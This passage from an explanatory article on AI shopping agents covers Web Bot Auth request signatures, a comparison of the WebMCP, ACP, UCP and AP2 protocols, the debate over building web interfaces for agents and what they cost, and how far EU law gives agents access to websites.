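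Not every case will be that clear. For example, someone has to decide whether waterproof walking shoes count as running shoes. The agent may also misunderstand her and write the wrong conditions, and if she signs them without reading them, her signature will still be proof that she agreed to them.

### Web Bot Auth: a signature on each request

A browser can claim any name in its user-agent string, so a site can't trust a visitor that says it is ChatGPT. Web Bot Auth replaces the claim with a signature. The company that runs the agent creates a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own website. The agent then adds headers like these to each request:

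```
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.movehelper.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
                 created=1780000000;expires=1780000060;
                 keyid="k7...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mZ4x...:
```

The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. The signature covers the site's name and, in this example, expires after a minute, so a thief who copied it couldn't use it at another shop or after it expired. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began recognising signed agents in 2025, with ChatGPT's agent among the first. Visa built its scheme for shopping agents on the same method.

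The signature identifies the company behind the agent, but not Ines or what she asked for. It also suits agents that run on a company's servers better than agents that run on her laptop. If a browser maker put the same private key in every copy of its browser, the key would soon circulate among scrapers, so each copy would need its own key or would have to fetch signatures from the maker.

These interfaces leave different records, and a shop would need more than one of them to reconstruct a disputed purchase:

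| | Identifies the agent's operator | Shows what Ines approved | Limits the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebMCP | No | Only if the page asks her to confirm | No, the session allows everything else too |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | No | Only by letting the site refuse it |
| ACP | Yes | The final order, as the agent reports it | One shop, a maximum amount, an expiry time |
| UCP | Yes | The final order, signed if the shop also uses AP2 | The functions the shop lists |
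| AP2 | Through the protocol it is used with | Yes, with her signature | The conditions she signed |

A signature also makes an agent easier to block, as Perplexity feared with Comet, so operators will want to use one mainly when it brings a benefit, such as fewer challenges from bot filters.

### Whether to rebuild the web for agents

In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025), Xing Han Lù and colleagues argue that researchers should design web interfaces for agents instead of training agents to cope with pages designed for people. A screenshot leaves out much of what a page contains, while the page's full structure can overwhelm a model with text. They propose an "agentic web interface" that would be standardised, safe and cheap for sites to host, and would keep people in control.

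Apple's browser engineers, by contrast, say that if an agent can't work out how to use a page, the page's HTML and ARIA labels (which describe controls to screen readers) are poor. Fixing them would help blind users as well as agents. Describing the same actions again in JavaScript wouldn't remove the ambiguity, since the model would still choose a tool by reading its name and description.

Farolino (2026) replies that Apple doesn't follow this advice. Mac applications are known for good accessibility, yet Siri operates them through actions that each app's developer has declared, much like WebMCP's tools. He also cites studies by independent developers in which WebMCP was three to eight times cheaper than clicking. The comparison with Siri is good, but it leaves out trust. People choose which apps to install on a Mac, whereas an agent on the web may read tool descriptions from any site it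 visits.

In the TAG's review, a Shopify developer argued that defining every site's tools in HTML would take years. Browser makers could agree on a standard way to label an "add to cart" button, but Shopify's tools already include searching a shop's policies and switching between versions of a product, and other kinds of site will need quite different tools.

The TAG has not reached a decision. In an interim comment on October 26, it accepted that WebMCP addresses real problems of speed, cost and brittleness. Its members worried that sites might end up with functions only agents can reach and neglect the pages people use. At an earlier meeting, a member described a demonstration in which the developer had written the limits for a value in the tool's description, although HTML has attributes for a minimum and a maximum. An ordinary form would have enforced the limits for everyone.

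Agents could also improve accessibility. Osman describes how Léonie Watson, who chairs the W3C's board and uses a screen reader, can search for clothes, ask about them and add them to her basket by talking to an assistant. This is close to the only way she can shop for clothes independently. Osman concludes that simply opposing WebMCP isn't the answer, and that the aim should be to keep this benefit without letting the human interface deteriorate.

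### Who would pay for a second interface

Every site already pays for the pages people use, so an interface for agents is an added expense. Steiner and colleagues compared four interfaces and note that only ordinary HTML pages work with existing sites and need no effort from the shop. Perera puts the cost of building and maintaining an MCP server at $10,000 to more than $100,000 and says that most sites earn nothing directly from serving agents. He gives no source for either claim, but even a much lower cost could be more than an MCP server is worth to a small shop.

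A platform can spread the cost of building tools for agents across many sites. If Shopify spent $1 million on tools that a million shops could use, each shop's share would be a dollar. But every shop gets the same tools, and *🚨 Breaking 🚨 Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP*, from nekuda, a company that works on shopping agents, found that some of them broke on certain pages for this reason. A town council with its own parking permit form has no such platform, and few residents will ask for one.

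WebMCP costs less to develop than a separate API when a tool can reuse the page's existing code, and this is its developers' best answer to the cost problem. Chromium's engineers hope most tools will be thin wrappers around that code, but they list duplicated work as a risk. Google says highly complex sites will probably need some rewriting.

Maintaining these tools may be harder to fund than building them. A shop will quickly fix a broken "Buy" button because sales collapse without it. But if only one order in 500 comes through an agent's tool, a fault in the tool could go unnoticed for weeks, especially when the agent falls back to clicking without reporting it. As agents place more orders, shops will have more reason to test the tools. In the meantime, agents will rely on the screen, and the better they get at using it, the less a shop loses by not offering tools at all.

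Some site owners won't want an agent interface even if they can afford to build one. A news site funded by advertising, for example, gains little from an agent that fetches an article in one call. According to Google's documentation, WebMCP keeps a site's brand and design intact because tools run on the visible page, but that helps only if the customer is watching. Owners who do build an interface will tend to include only the functions they want agents to use.

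### Using European law to require access

No European rule outside banking appears to give a customer's agent a general right to operate a website. The closest is the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give users, and companies the users authorize, free and continuous access to the data those users have provided or generated. The Act covers Amazon's marketplace, so Ines could let an agent read her Amazon orders, but it doesn't give the agent a right to place one.

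The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is even less help to a shopping agent. It lets people share the data that connected products such as cars and appliances produce, but an online shop's checkout isn't a connected product.

Competition authorities have begun to intervene on behalf of AI companies in some cases. Meta barred general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's API for businesses from January 2026. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban, and the European Commission told Meta in February 2026 that it also intended to impose temporary measures. Meta then offered AI companies access in Europe for a fee, and the dispute shifted from whether they could use the API to how much they should pay. The dispute concerns assistants offered to people through WhatsApp, not agents that operate a person's own account.

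A case about Android is more relevant to computer-use agents. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must give rival AI services the same access to the phone's features that its own assistant, Gemini, has. An agent with that access could do more on the phone, but a shop could still block it.

Both cases depend on the size of the company involved. A duty based on market power can apply to Meta, Google or, in Italy, Ryanair, usually after years of argument about what counts as fair access. The shop that sold Ines her coffee grinder has no such duty, so it can refuse agents, ignore them or build them an interface.
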